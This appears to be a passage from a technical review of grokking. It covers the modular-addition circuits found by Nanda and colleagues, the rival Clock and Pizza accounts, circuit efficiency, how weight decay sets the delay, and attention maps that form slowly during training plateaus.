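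There is strong evidence that waves at the key frequencies carry the answer, but weaker evidence about exactly how the network multiplies them in the middle of the calculation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing those neurons with their formulas, while leaving the other 79 unchanged, increased the loss by only 3%. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda acknowledged that some details of the model remained unexplained.

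### Restricted loss and excluded loss

During training, the network contains both memorised answers and a developing rule, and ordinary loss measures their combined effect. Nanda and colleagues separated the two by using the fact that the rule involves only a few frequencies. For a given candidate answer, the logits for all possible input pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a weighted sum of 12,769 standard patterns made from waves in a and b. The transform loses no information, so the team could delete chosen patterns, convert the rest back into logits and calculate the loss.

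Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the constant pattern and the twenty patterns that make up the cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would perform with the generalising circuit alone. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same work, calls this measure trig loss and plots it separately for training pairs and test pairs. The two curves are almost identical, whereas the loss would be lower on the training pairs if the remaining patterns still carried memorised answers.

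To calculate excluded loss, the team made the opposite deletion, removing the waves at the key frequencies and keeping everything else, then measured the loss on the training pairs only. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over thousands of patterns, so deleting a few of them should barely affect the memorising circuit, but it removes everything the generalising circuit uses. If excluded loss equals training loss, the network isn't using the key frequencies to answer its training examples. The further excluded loss rises above training loss, the more the network relies on them. Test pairs would be useless here because the memorising circuit doesn't answer them correctly even before the deletion.

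Both measures require knowing the final frequencies, which differ between runs. The team also tried a version of excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result. This version gave broadly similar curves without requiring knowledge of the final frequencies, but using it still means assuming that the solution consists of waves. A later section discusses whether such measures could predict a jump in advance.

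### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High | Rise |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | High and flat | Fall smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Fall sharply |

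In the first phase, training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its training examples without the key frequencies. The weights grow considerably, and nothing the network learns helps with the test pairs.

Over the next 8,000 epochs, while training loss and test loss stay flat, excluded loss rises steadily because deleting the key frequencies increasingly damages the network's answers on the training set. The network is replacing one way of producing the same answers with another. Nanda writes in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that this smooth exchange was surprising. Weight decay probably drives it, and the next section examines why weight decay would favour the new circuit.

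The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after the generalising circuit has formed. Until then, the circuit's correct scores on unseen pairs are mixed with essentially arbitrary scores from the memorising circuit. Test loss falls once the memorising circuit has shrunk enough for the correct scores to outweigh the arbitrary ones. Nanda and colleagues tested this by calculating accuracy with only the key frequencies left in. It was higher than the full network's accuracy during training, so the network could already have answered more of the test pairs correctly without its other signals.

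The order of events is well supported, but the boundaries between the phases are less clear than the table suggests. Restricted loss continues to fall during cleanup, so the generalising circuit is still getting stronger. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* describes overlapping stages for the same run, in which the generalising circuit improves rapidly between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 and the network removes memorised answers between 9,000 and 13,000. The sudden fall in test loss therefore comes from two fast changes at nearly the same time. By around epoch 10,000, the hidden measures had been moving in the right direction for thousands of epochs, which rules out the idea that the network wandered at random until it came across the solution at that point.

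### How far the result carries over

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more runs with different random starts. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which varied from run to run. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

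All the other networks the team trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the same algorithm, whether they had one layer or two. The fit wasn't always close. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, cosines at the key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. When the team replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, several networks grokked, but their embeddings were spread over many more frequencies.

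The three phases are more sensitive to training conditions than the algorithm is. With 113 numbers, the network grokked when it trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, it generalised immediately, and with 20% or less it failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 401 numbers, the team couldn't produce grokking, because the network either generalised at once or never did. Networks can evidently learn this circuit without a long memorising phase first, so the separation between circuit formation and cleanup appears only in a fairly narrow range of settings.

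The evidence from other tasks is more limited. For five-digit addition and the other tasks that grokked when data were scarce, the team compared only loss curves and didn't trace a circuit through training. The five-digit task showed that one overall loss curve can hide several jumps. With fresh data at every step, the loss fell in a series of small drops, one for each digit of the answer.

A network of a different design went through the phases in a different order. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs. Like the transformer, it memorised its training pairs first. At that stage, the only test pairs it got right were training pairs in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5. Test loss then dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. Weight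 decay was already removing unwanted frequencies from each neuron, but it became the dominant force only from about step 10,000, when it slowly brought test accuracy up to 100%. In the transformer, by contrast, the total size of the weights fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup. A generalising circuit can therefore form without the weights falling.

The same experiments help explain where the frequencies come from. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that, when the starting weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron compete. The one that starts out strongest and whose waves in the input and output weights are best aligned is likely to prevail. Their proof uses neurons that square their input, so each neuron's effect on the output depends on the square of its input weights times its output weights. This product of three factors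 amplifies small advantages in the same way as the three-weight example in the previous section. If one weight in that example starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, and each grows in proportion to its own square, the first is about ten times larger by the time it reaches 1.

Why training produces waves at all is a separate question from which frequency wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and traces their appearance to statistical regularities in the training data, which enter the largest terms of the gradient and favour particular frequencies.

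Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the algorithm to a harder problem, combining two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. Adding angles is a special case, since the entries of a rotation matrix are cosines and sines. The network they studied most closely used two kinds of matrix, learning one at around epoch 250 and the other at around epoch 50,000. Other runs learned different kinds of matrix, and in a different order.

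This extension is now in doubt. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that they sorted the rearrangements into related sets, called cosets, instead of multiplying matrices. Yet the matrix account had passed tests much like those for modular addition. It explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell when Chughtai and colleagues discarded the rest. Such tests can identify the patterns that carry an answer even when the explanation of how the network computes them is wrong.

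### Different algorithms for the same sum

A similar dispute exists about modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to always weight the two numbers equally, which removed the step in which attention could multiply the waves. These networks still learned to add, using a method the team named Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock method of adding angles.

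The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, ten and five add up to three. Ten is at (0.5, −0.866) and five is at (−0.866, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.183, −0.183), in the direction of 225°. One and two also add up to three, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to three lie on this line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network has to identify the line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this by taking an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

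The weakness of the method is that midpoints near the centre are hard to place. One and seven are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre itself, which lies on every line. This leaves a trace in the logits, which contain an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The team then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks with strong attention looked like Clocks and those with weak attention looked like Pizzas. The transition was fairly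 sharp and also depended on the network's width.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. The criterion for a circle was strict, so these percentages may understate how common circles were, but nobody had yet worked out how the remaining networks added.

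Later work challenges the division into Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group. In networks with normal attention and those with fixed attention, the inputs formed the filled disc that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't occur naturally.

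If they are right, the middle step of Nanda and colleagues' account needs correcting. Attention would mostly add the waves for a and b, and the neurons would do most of the conversion into waves in a + b. He and colleagues showed how neurons can do this in an experiment on their network without attention. After training, they replaced each neuron's response with an absolute value or a square, and accuracy remained at 100%. With a linear or cubed response, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The network therefore depended on the part of the response that is the same for positive and negative inputs, which is also the part the Pizza method requires.

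McCracken and colleagues argue that all these variants follow a single, more general plan, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us work out a number's remainder after division by 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those are 3 and 10, for example, the remainder after division by 91 must be 10. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the only one in every group. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 barely separates the right answer, 17, from 9, but frequency 35 rules out 9.

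The plan also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks followed this pattern across a wide range of moduli, except those with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency, as the network of He and colleagues did. No one has yet explained why a learned embedding or an extra layer makes such a difference. How alike networks that follow the plan are depends on the level of detail, since removing a circle can make two of them fail on different inputs.

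The dispute has little effect on conclusions about the timing of grokking. Restricted loss and excluded loss depend on which frequencies reach the logits, so they measure the growth of the generalising circuit whether attention or the neurons do the multiplying. Both would need redefining for a network whose answers didn't rely on a few frequencies.

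## What makes the general circuit grow after the training data are fitted

The modular addition transformer had fitted its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its generalising circuit kept growing for thousands of epochs. In the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to help. A stronger circuit needs larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Shrinking the weights that store the memorised answers would offset this penalty, but then the training loss should rise, because the new circuit is still too weak to replace them.

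Nanda replied that the exchange does seem to happen, citing the smooth rise in excluded loss. He guessed that the memorising weights shrink at the same time, but had not investigated enough to be confident.

The post gives part of an explanation. Once the training loss levels off, the push towards a better fit and the pull towards smaller weights roughly balance, but they don't cancel in every direction. If a change lets the network give the same answers with smaller weights, both push the network towards it. For example, a network that treats x + y and y + x as the same sum has only half as many answers to store. This explains why training would favour a finished rule, but Kokotajlo was asking about a rule that has barely started to form.

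### A model with three weights

A small calculation shows how a very weak circuit can grow. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and on every training example the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by

$$z=\alpha m+\beta uv$$

Here m is a memorising weight, and u and v are the two parts of a generalising circuit, which work only in combination. The constants α and β set how much each route adds to the logit. All three weights decay at rate λ. If g is the amount by which the training loss falls per unit increase in z, then under gradient flow

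$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\alpha g-\lambda m,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\beta g v-\lambda u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\beta g u-\lambda v$$

When the memorising weight stops changing, the push on it equals the decay, so g = λm/α. The push is therefore small but not zero. Weight decay keeps eroding the memorised answers, which leaves a little error, and that error also acts on u and v. If u and v are equal and small, substituting for g gives

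$$\frac{du}{dt}=\lambda\left(\frac{\beta m}{\alpha}-1\right)u$$

With α = 1, β = 2 and m = 10, the circuit grows at a rate of 19λ. Raising u and v from zero to a small value ε adds λε² to the weight penalty but lowers the training loss by 20λε². The reduction is twenty times the added penalty however small ε is, and the circuit can start growing before any memorisation is removed. The memorising weight shrinks afterwards, because the higher logit weakens the training-loss gradient that had kept it large.

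With cross-entropy loss, m settles at 10 when λ is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The network then moves between these two states:

| | Memorising only | After the generalising circuit takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising weight m | 10 | 0.5 |
| Each general weight (u = v) | Close to 0 | 2.5 |
| Logit z | 10 | 13 |
| Training loss | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total squared weights | 100 | 12.7 |
| Penalised loss | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

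The early growth is exponential, as in the two-weight growth law, so the time needed to reach a given size depends on the starting size only through its logarithm. Growing from 0.0001 to 0.1 takes about 0.36/λ units of time, and starting a thousand times smaller only doubles that time. On a new input where the memorising weight pushes towards the wrong answer, the network answers correctly only once βuv exceeds αm, long after the growth began.

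Weaker decay lengthens the delay. Halving λ makes m settle slightly higher, at 10.6, and slows the circuit's growth to 53% of its former speed. If decay is too strong, above about 0.75, it holds m below 0.5 and the seed shrinks. The seed also shrinks if the generalising circuit is too inefficient, which in the original example means a β below 0.1.

The result depends on the circuit having only two parts. With three, weight decay can shrink small weights faster than the gradient grows them, as in the three-weight growth law. With the same numbers, the circuit would grow only if its weights started above 0.05, even though the finished circuit might incur a far smaller weight-decay penalty than memorising.

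### Circuit efficiency

In the toy model, the memorising circuit needs a total squared weight of 100 to produce a logit of 10, while the generalising circuit needs only 10. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit more efficient if it produces a given logit with smaller weights. They argue that a network will grok if its generalising circuit is more efficient than its memorising circuit but is learned more slowly.

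They first checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that gave the right answer everywhere and one that was right only on the training examples. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, which training adjusted. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the other. When they made the general table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables could be learned equally quickly, test loss fell alongside training loss.

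They attribute the difference in efficiency to the amount of training data. Each new example adds to what a memorising circuit has to store, whereas a correct rule already covers it. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small datasets and less efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between. Pope (2022) had made a related argument, about training updates instead of efficiency, in *Hypothesis*, a forum post on why gradient descent might prefer general circuits. Every training example strengthens the circuits that answer it correctly, so a circuit that serves many examples is strengthened more often.

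Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be to reach a given logit in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They made networks memorise by giving the training pairs random answers. For networks that generalised, they used large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' size came from the expected waves. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, but the generalising networks didn't.

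The theory also predicted an effect that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported. A network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. The team found this effect and named it ungrokking. Test accuracy collapsed below a sharply defined dataset size, and this threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for an explanation based on efficiency, because the network already answered all the remaining examples correctly and did not need to change to fit them.

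The two circuits should be closely matched near the critical size. The team trained 200 networks in that region, and at least six settled at middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't necessarily follow from it.

Efficiency explains why the generalising circuit eventually dominates, but Varma and colleagues do not explain why it develops more slowly. They also regard their account as incomplete because networks can grok without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent may have some other inherent bias towards efficient circuits.

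### What sets the length of the delay

If weight decay supplies the error that drives the growth, the delay should be roughly inversely proportional to the decay multiplied by the learning rate. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived this for a class of networks trained on squared error. In these networks, multiplying every weight by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power D of that factor. They split the right answers into patterns, each with a strength Λ that measures how easily small changes to the weights can alter the output along that pattern. Once the network has fitted its training data, the fraction of each pattern that remains as error is

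$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda+D\lambda}$$

With one hidden layer, D is 2, so a pattern with Λ = 98λ keeps 2% of its error, while one with Λ = 2λ keeps 50%. The patterns that the network's existing features express worst therefore keep the largest share of their error. That error can then strengthen the features, while weight decay weakens them. Pracher and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that correcting a pattern makes it easier to express.

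The theory was tested on modular addition by training networks at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The delays followed the predicted inverse scaling, and weight decay above a certain strength prevented generalisation. A transformer showed the same scaling, although it doesn't meet the theory's assumptions.

A smaller sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows both limits. It used arithmetic modulo 97 with ten runs at each setting:

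| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, made grokking happen about six times sooner, so the inverse relationship is only approximate. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), which covers 66 main runs of small transformers, the delay scaled with the learning rate to the power −1.02 and with weight decay to the power −1.26. The uncertainty on the weight decay exponent is 0.21, large enough that the true value could be −1.

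These measurements don't settle what is happening during the delay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* attributes it to the time the weights take to shrink to a critical size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) summarises this type of account as

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

where V is the total squared weight, measured when the network finishes memorising and at the critical size, η is the learning rate and κ is a constant fitted to the optimiser. The formula contains the same inverse relationship but says nothing about a growing circuit. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, even derived the relationship for linear models, whose features can't change at all. The length of a delay is therefore weak evidence that features are growing, and researchers need to measure the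 features directly.

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) proved in *Grokking as Structural Inference* that the gradient reaching a transformer's attention is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss. Memorising drives the loss towards zero, so attention stops learning until weight decay has eroded the memorised answers and the training loss rises slightly. They calculated that this delay lasts at least 2/λ times the logarithm of how far the weights must shrink. In the toy model, by contrast, the generalising circuit grows throughout the delay. The steady rise in excluded loss in Nanda's transformer fits continuous growth better. Hidajat and colleagues' measurements are also compatible with continuous growth, since the attention gradient fell by orders of magnitude but didn't vanish.

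There is also disagreement about whether weight decay speeds up or delays generalisation. In the model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), stronger decay lengthens the delay and eventually prevents generalisation. The delay also grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size of the useful feature, as in the toy model. An experiment with 400 examples and no weight decay showed this scaling. The two views can both be right if the error has different sources. In the toy model, the circuit grows at a rate of βg − λ. If decay keeps the error g above zero, more decay speeds up growth, up to a point, but if the error comes from somewhere else, decay only slows growth.

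### Lazy and rich training

In networks that grok without weight decay, the error must come from another source. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute it to features that are poorly suited to the task. In lazy training, a network fits its examples while its internal features barely change from their random starting state, whereas in rich training the features change too. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and imperfectly, and later learns features that generalise.

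They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while the total size of its weights increased. Explanations based on shrinking weights cannot account for this result. They then analysed a simpler problem, in which the right answer is half the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. With D inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With an amount of data in between, a network can generalise only by changing its features.

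Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features barely change at first. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed the delay. Adjusting the constant also made grokking gradually disappear in the one-layer transformer design that Nanda and colleagues had used.

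This shows that grokking can happen without the weights shrinking. The efficiency account may still hold where weight decay is present, and ungrokking is hard to explain without some penalty for memorising. In both accounts, the error that remains after the network appears to have fitted the training data drives the later learning. Without weight decay, the small remaining training loss is enough to drive it.

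In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that a network's internal features start improving before grokking begins. They measured how well the features separated inputs with different answers on modular addition, composing permutations and sparse parity. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total improvement on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy started to rise. Chou and colleagues conclude that features improve slowly throughout training, while the output layer adapts quickly to the training examples and is biased towards them until the features catch up.

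The same measurements showed that hidden progress didn't cause the delay in a published example of grokking on handwritten digits. The features got worse early in training, and test accuracy ended at around 80%, on a task where a standard older method reaches nearly 98%. The delay disappeared when the team used normal starting weights and the full training set.

### Which loss falls

In the toy model, growing the generalising circuit lowers both the training loss and the penalised loss. Real runs don't always show this. Pope pointed to a replication of grokking in which the loss on held-out examples began to fall around step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss stayed flat or rose until about step 23,000. He concluded that whatever was causing generalisation wasn't lowering the training loss at first. Rohin Shah, who was then defending a different explanation and later worked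 on circuit efficiency, agreed that this was important evidence and that the explanation he was defending hadn't predicted it.

The usual explanation is that each small step toward the general circuit lowers the penalised loss, which is the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. This happened in the parity task of Pearce and colleagues, where the benefit of smaller weights outweighed a slight drop in the network's confidence. If that explanation is right, training can keep lowering the penalised loss on the way to the general circuit even while the training loss is flat or rising.

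Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, separated learning from training loss more clearly. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31, using 768 pairs for training and 193 for testing. Their optimiser shrank the weights slightly at each update and then took a step of fixed length, however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving even where the loss was almost flat. They chose the settings and an observation window, from update 4,500 to 12,000, in earlier trials and fixed both before starting 20 new runs, each with new random weights and a new split of the data.

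During the window, training accuracy was 100% in every run and the training loss varied by only 6.3% to 7.8%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer, enough to rank it first among 31 answers.

To find out when the features became useful, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan froze them and fitted a new output layer using only the training pairs. This refit first reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own output layers reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The features could therefore support the rule thousands of updates before the network's answers followed it.

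The share of the variation in the features that depended only on the sum a + b also rose, from about 2% to 12%. Most of this rise came from the removal of other activity. The variation that depended only on the sum grew by between 22% and 31%, while total variation fell to about a fifth of its starting level.

The penalised loss helps make sense of these runs, although the optimiser wasn't following its slope. The squared size of the hidden weights fell by about four-fifths during the window. Even at 0.00001 per unit of squared weight, the drop in the penalty would have outweighed any rise in the training loss, so the penalised loss could have fallen while the training loss stayed nearly flat.

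The training loss still fell by 1.5% to 3.4% while the networks' own held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore ran a stricter test, with addition modulo 23, in which held-out accuracy had to reach 90% without a meaningful fall in training loss. They required 18 successes in 20 runs and got 10. In a second test, which required only 50% accuracy, all 20 new runs succeeded. An initial search for suitable settings, with 96 runs modulo 17, had produced none that qualified.

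In a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the training loss rose during generalisation. The median increase was 33% while the network was learning held-out pairs whose reversed versions were also held out. All ten runs kept every training pair correct at each check and ended with at least 99.9% accuracy on held-out pairs. An output multiplier that the researchers had built in caused the rise. It started at 2 and decayed towards 1, gradually making the predictions less confident. When they fixed the multiplier or left it out, the training loss fell instead. The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule while its training loss rises for another reason. With two transformer blocks, the loss still rose during generalisation, but the networks later began to get training pairs wrong.

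The refit was less informative in the transformer. It lagged behind the network's own answers until the team restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, which put it ahead. Restricting the network's own logits in the same way improved on those answers by about as much. The output already contained the useful signal, mixed with memorised terms, much as Nanda and colleagues had found.

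Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems for networks with one hidden layer. In the first, held-out accuracy goes from zero to 100% while the training loss stays within 0.0201 of the loss from giving every answer the same probability. In the second, the refit becomes accurate long before the network does, while the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, however close to zero that level is. Both theorems require specially constructed starting weights and very large networks. For addition modulo 101, the first needs at least 515,302 neurons, and the second's formula would give about 100 million. Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights reaches these starting points. The team also tried the first theorem's data split and similar updates with 512 neurons and random starting weights. The refit became accurate while the loss stayed nearly flat, but after 40,000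 updates the networks still misclassified a few training pairs and most held-out pairs.

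## Attention patterns that form during the plateau, and evidence from language models

Plateaus also occur when a network trains on fresh examples and has no memorised answers to remove. Researchers have found that the attention map is the slowest part to develop in several small transformers trained this way.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in its input. To update one position, an attention head takes a weighted sum of information from that position and others (in most language models, only earlier ones). An attention map is a table of these weights, with one row for each position being updated. Before training, the weights in a row are usually spread fairly evenly, but after training a row often has nearly all its weight on a few positions.

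### Attention during the plateau

In the task that Gopalani and Hu used, the model copies the first number and then adds neighbouring pairs modulo 17, so the right attention map is easy to specify. If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6. The third output depends only on 9 and 14, so the row of the map that produces it should put all its weight on those two numbers.

Their transformer had one layer and one attention head, and they trained it with Adam and no weight decay. They left out softmax, which normally makes attention weights positive and each row add up to 1, because other researchers had suggested that it causes abrupt learning by shrinking the gradient. The jump still happened without softmax, but the plateau was longer with it.

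Their progress measure is the share of the total attention weight that falls on the right positions:

$$\text{attention progress}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position j when the network computes output i, and Ω is the set of pairs in which output i really depends on position j. The bars take absolute values, since weights can be negative without softmax. The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training and never fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely moved.

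During the plateau, when the network could reliably copy only the first number, its other outputs were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The hidden states at different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The repetition follows from this, because the output layer gives nearly parallel states nearly the same scores.

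The states became parallel only after the attention layer, as one would expect if attention was passing similar blends of the input to every position. Transformers also seem to learn repetition easily. When Gopalani and Hu trained the same kind of network to repeat the first number sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

### Changing the attention map

These observations show that attention improves before the loss drops, but not that the drop depends on the improvement. Gopalani and Hu tested this in two ways. In some runs, they multiplied the attention weights at the right positions by a constant throughout training. In others, they took finished parts from a trained network, froze them, and trained everything else from random weights. The MLP in this table is the block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately after attention.

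| Change | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usual length | Peaks at about 0.95 |
| Weights at the right positions multiplied by 10 | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Weights at the right positions multiplied by 0.5 or 0.2 | Longer | Stays high for much longer |
| Finished embeddings and the weights that set the attention map | None | Peaks at about 0.45 |
| Finished embeddings and all attention weights | None | Peaks at about 0.15 |
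| Finished MLP or finished embeddings, without the attention weights | Still present | Still becomes high |

The runs with a finished attention map also had finished embeddings, but the last row shows that the embeddings alone don't remove the plateau. Multiplying by 10 also worked when the team started partway through training, at step 25, 50 or 75. The similarity dropped immediately and the network reached the solution sooner. Slow learning of the attention map is therefore both a sign and a cause of this plateau.

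Baherwani and colleagues found the same effect on two other tasks. In one, the network received sixteen bits and had to output sixteen more, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in separate drops, and the team traced one drop to two attention heads that shifted together from roughly even weights to the correct three positions for a single output bit. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. Computing the parity of three bits was evidently easy, and the network had spent most of the plateau finding which three to use.

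In the other task, each output depended on a small window of cells in an earlier row. The plateau grew as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length tested.

A finished attention map doesn't help until the rest of the network can use it. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a version of BERT, a transformer designed to fill in blanks, on 7 × 7 tables of numbers with about 30% of the entries missing. Every row of a table was a mixture of the same two patterns, so the missing entries could usually be worked out from the rest. For about 15,000 steps, the network copied the entries it could see and put zeros in the gaps. Then the loss dropped sharply. In the finished network, many attention heads concentrated on the row or column of the entry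 being processed.

Gopalani and colleagues copied the finished network's attention weights into the network at step 4,000, without any further training. The swap barely changed the average squared error on missing entries, which went from 0.224 to 0.225. The finished network's error was 0.013, and always answering zero would give about 0.222. In the later experiments on sums, the other layers could train with the finished attention in place, and they learned quickly.

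### Why attention is slow to form

Gopalani and Hu leave open why the attention map takes so long to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible answer, based on a model simple enough to solve. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The network has to learn the transformation and learn to ignore every vector except the last.

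Under their assumptions, two numbers describe the network's progress. One, w, measures how far the output weights have moved towards the right transformation. The other, a, is the difference between the attention score of the last vector and that of the others. Both start at zero, and while they are small they follow approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

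The gradient on attention is proportional to w, so attention doesn't move until the output weights have begun to improve. The gradient on the output weights is small because an even spread gives the last vector only 1/T of the attention. With τ = $T\sqrt d$, the solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and a = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At t = τ/10, w is 0.1 but a is only 0.005. After that, each speeds up the other, as in the two-weight growth law, and the loss falls throughout.

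The equations predict that the plateau grows in proportion to sequence length and the square root of d, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations of the model, the fitted exponents were 0.99 for length and 0.49 for d. Small transformers with ordinary attention, trained with Adam, also had longer plateaus for longer sequences and larger vectors, but the exponents were 0.80 for length and 1.29 for d. The simple model therefore correctly predicts the direction of these effects in real transformers, but not their size.

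Repetition in the data shortened the plateau. If the relevant vector appeared B times in each sequence, the plateau in the simple model was about B times shorter, because evenly spread attention already gave that vector B times as much weight.

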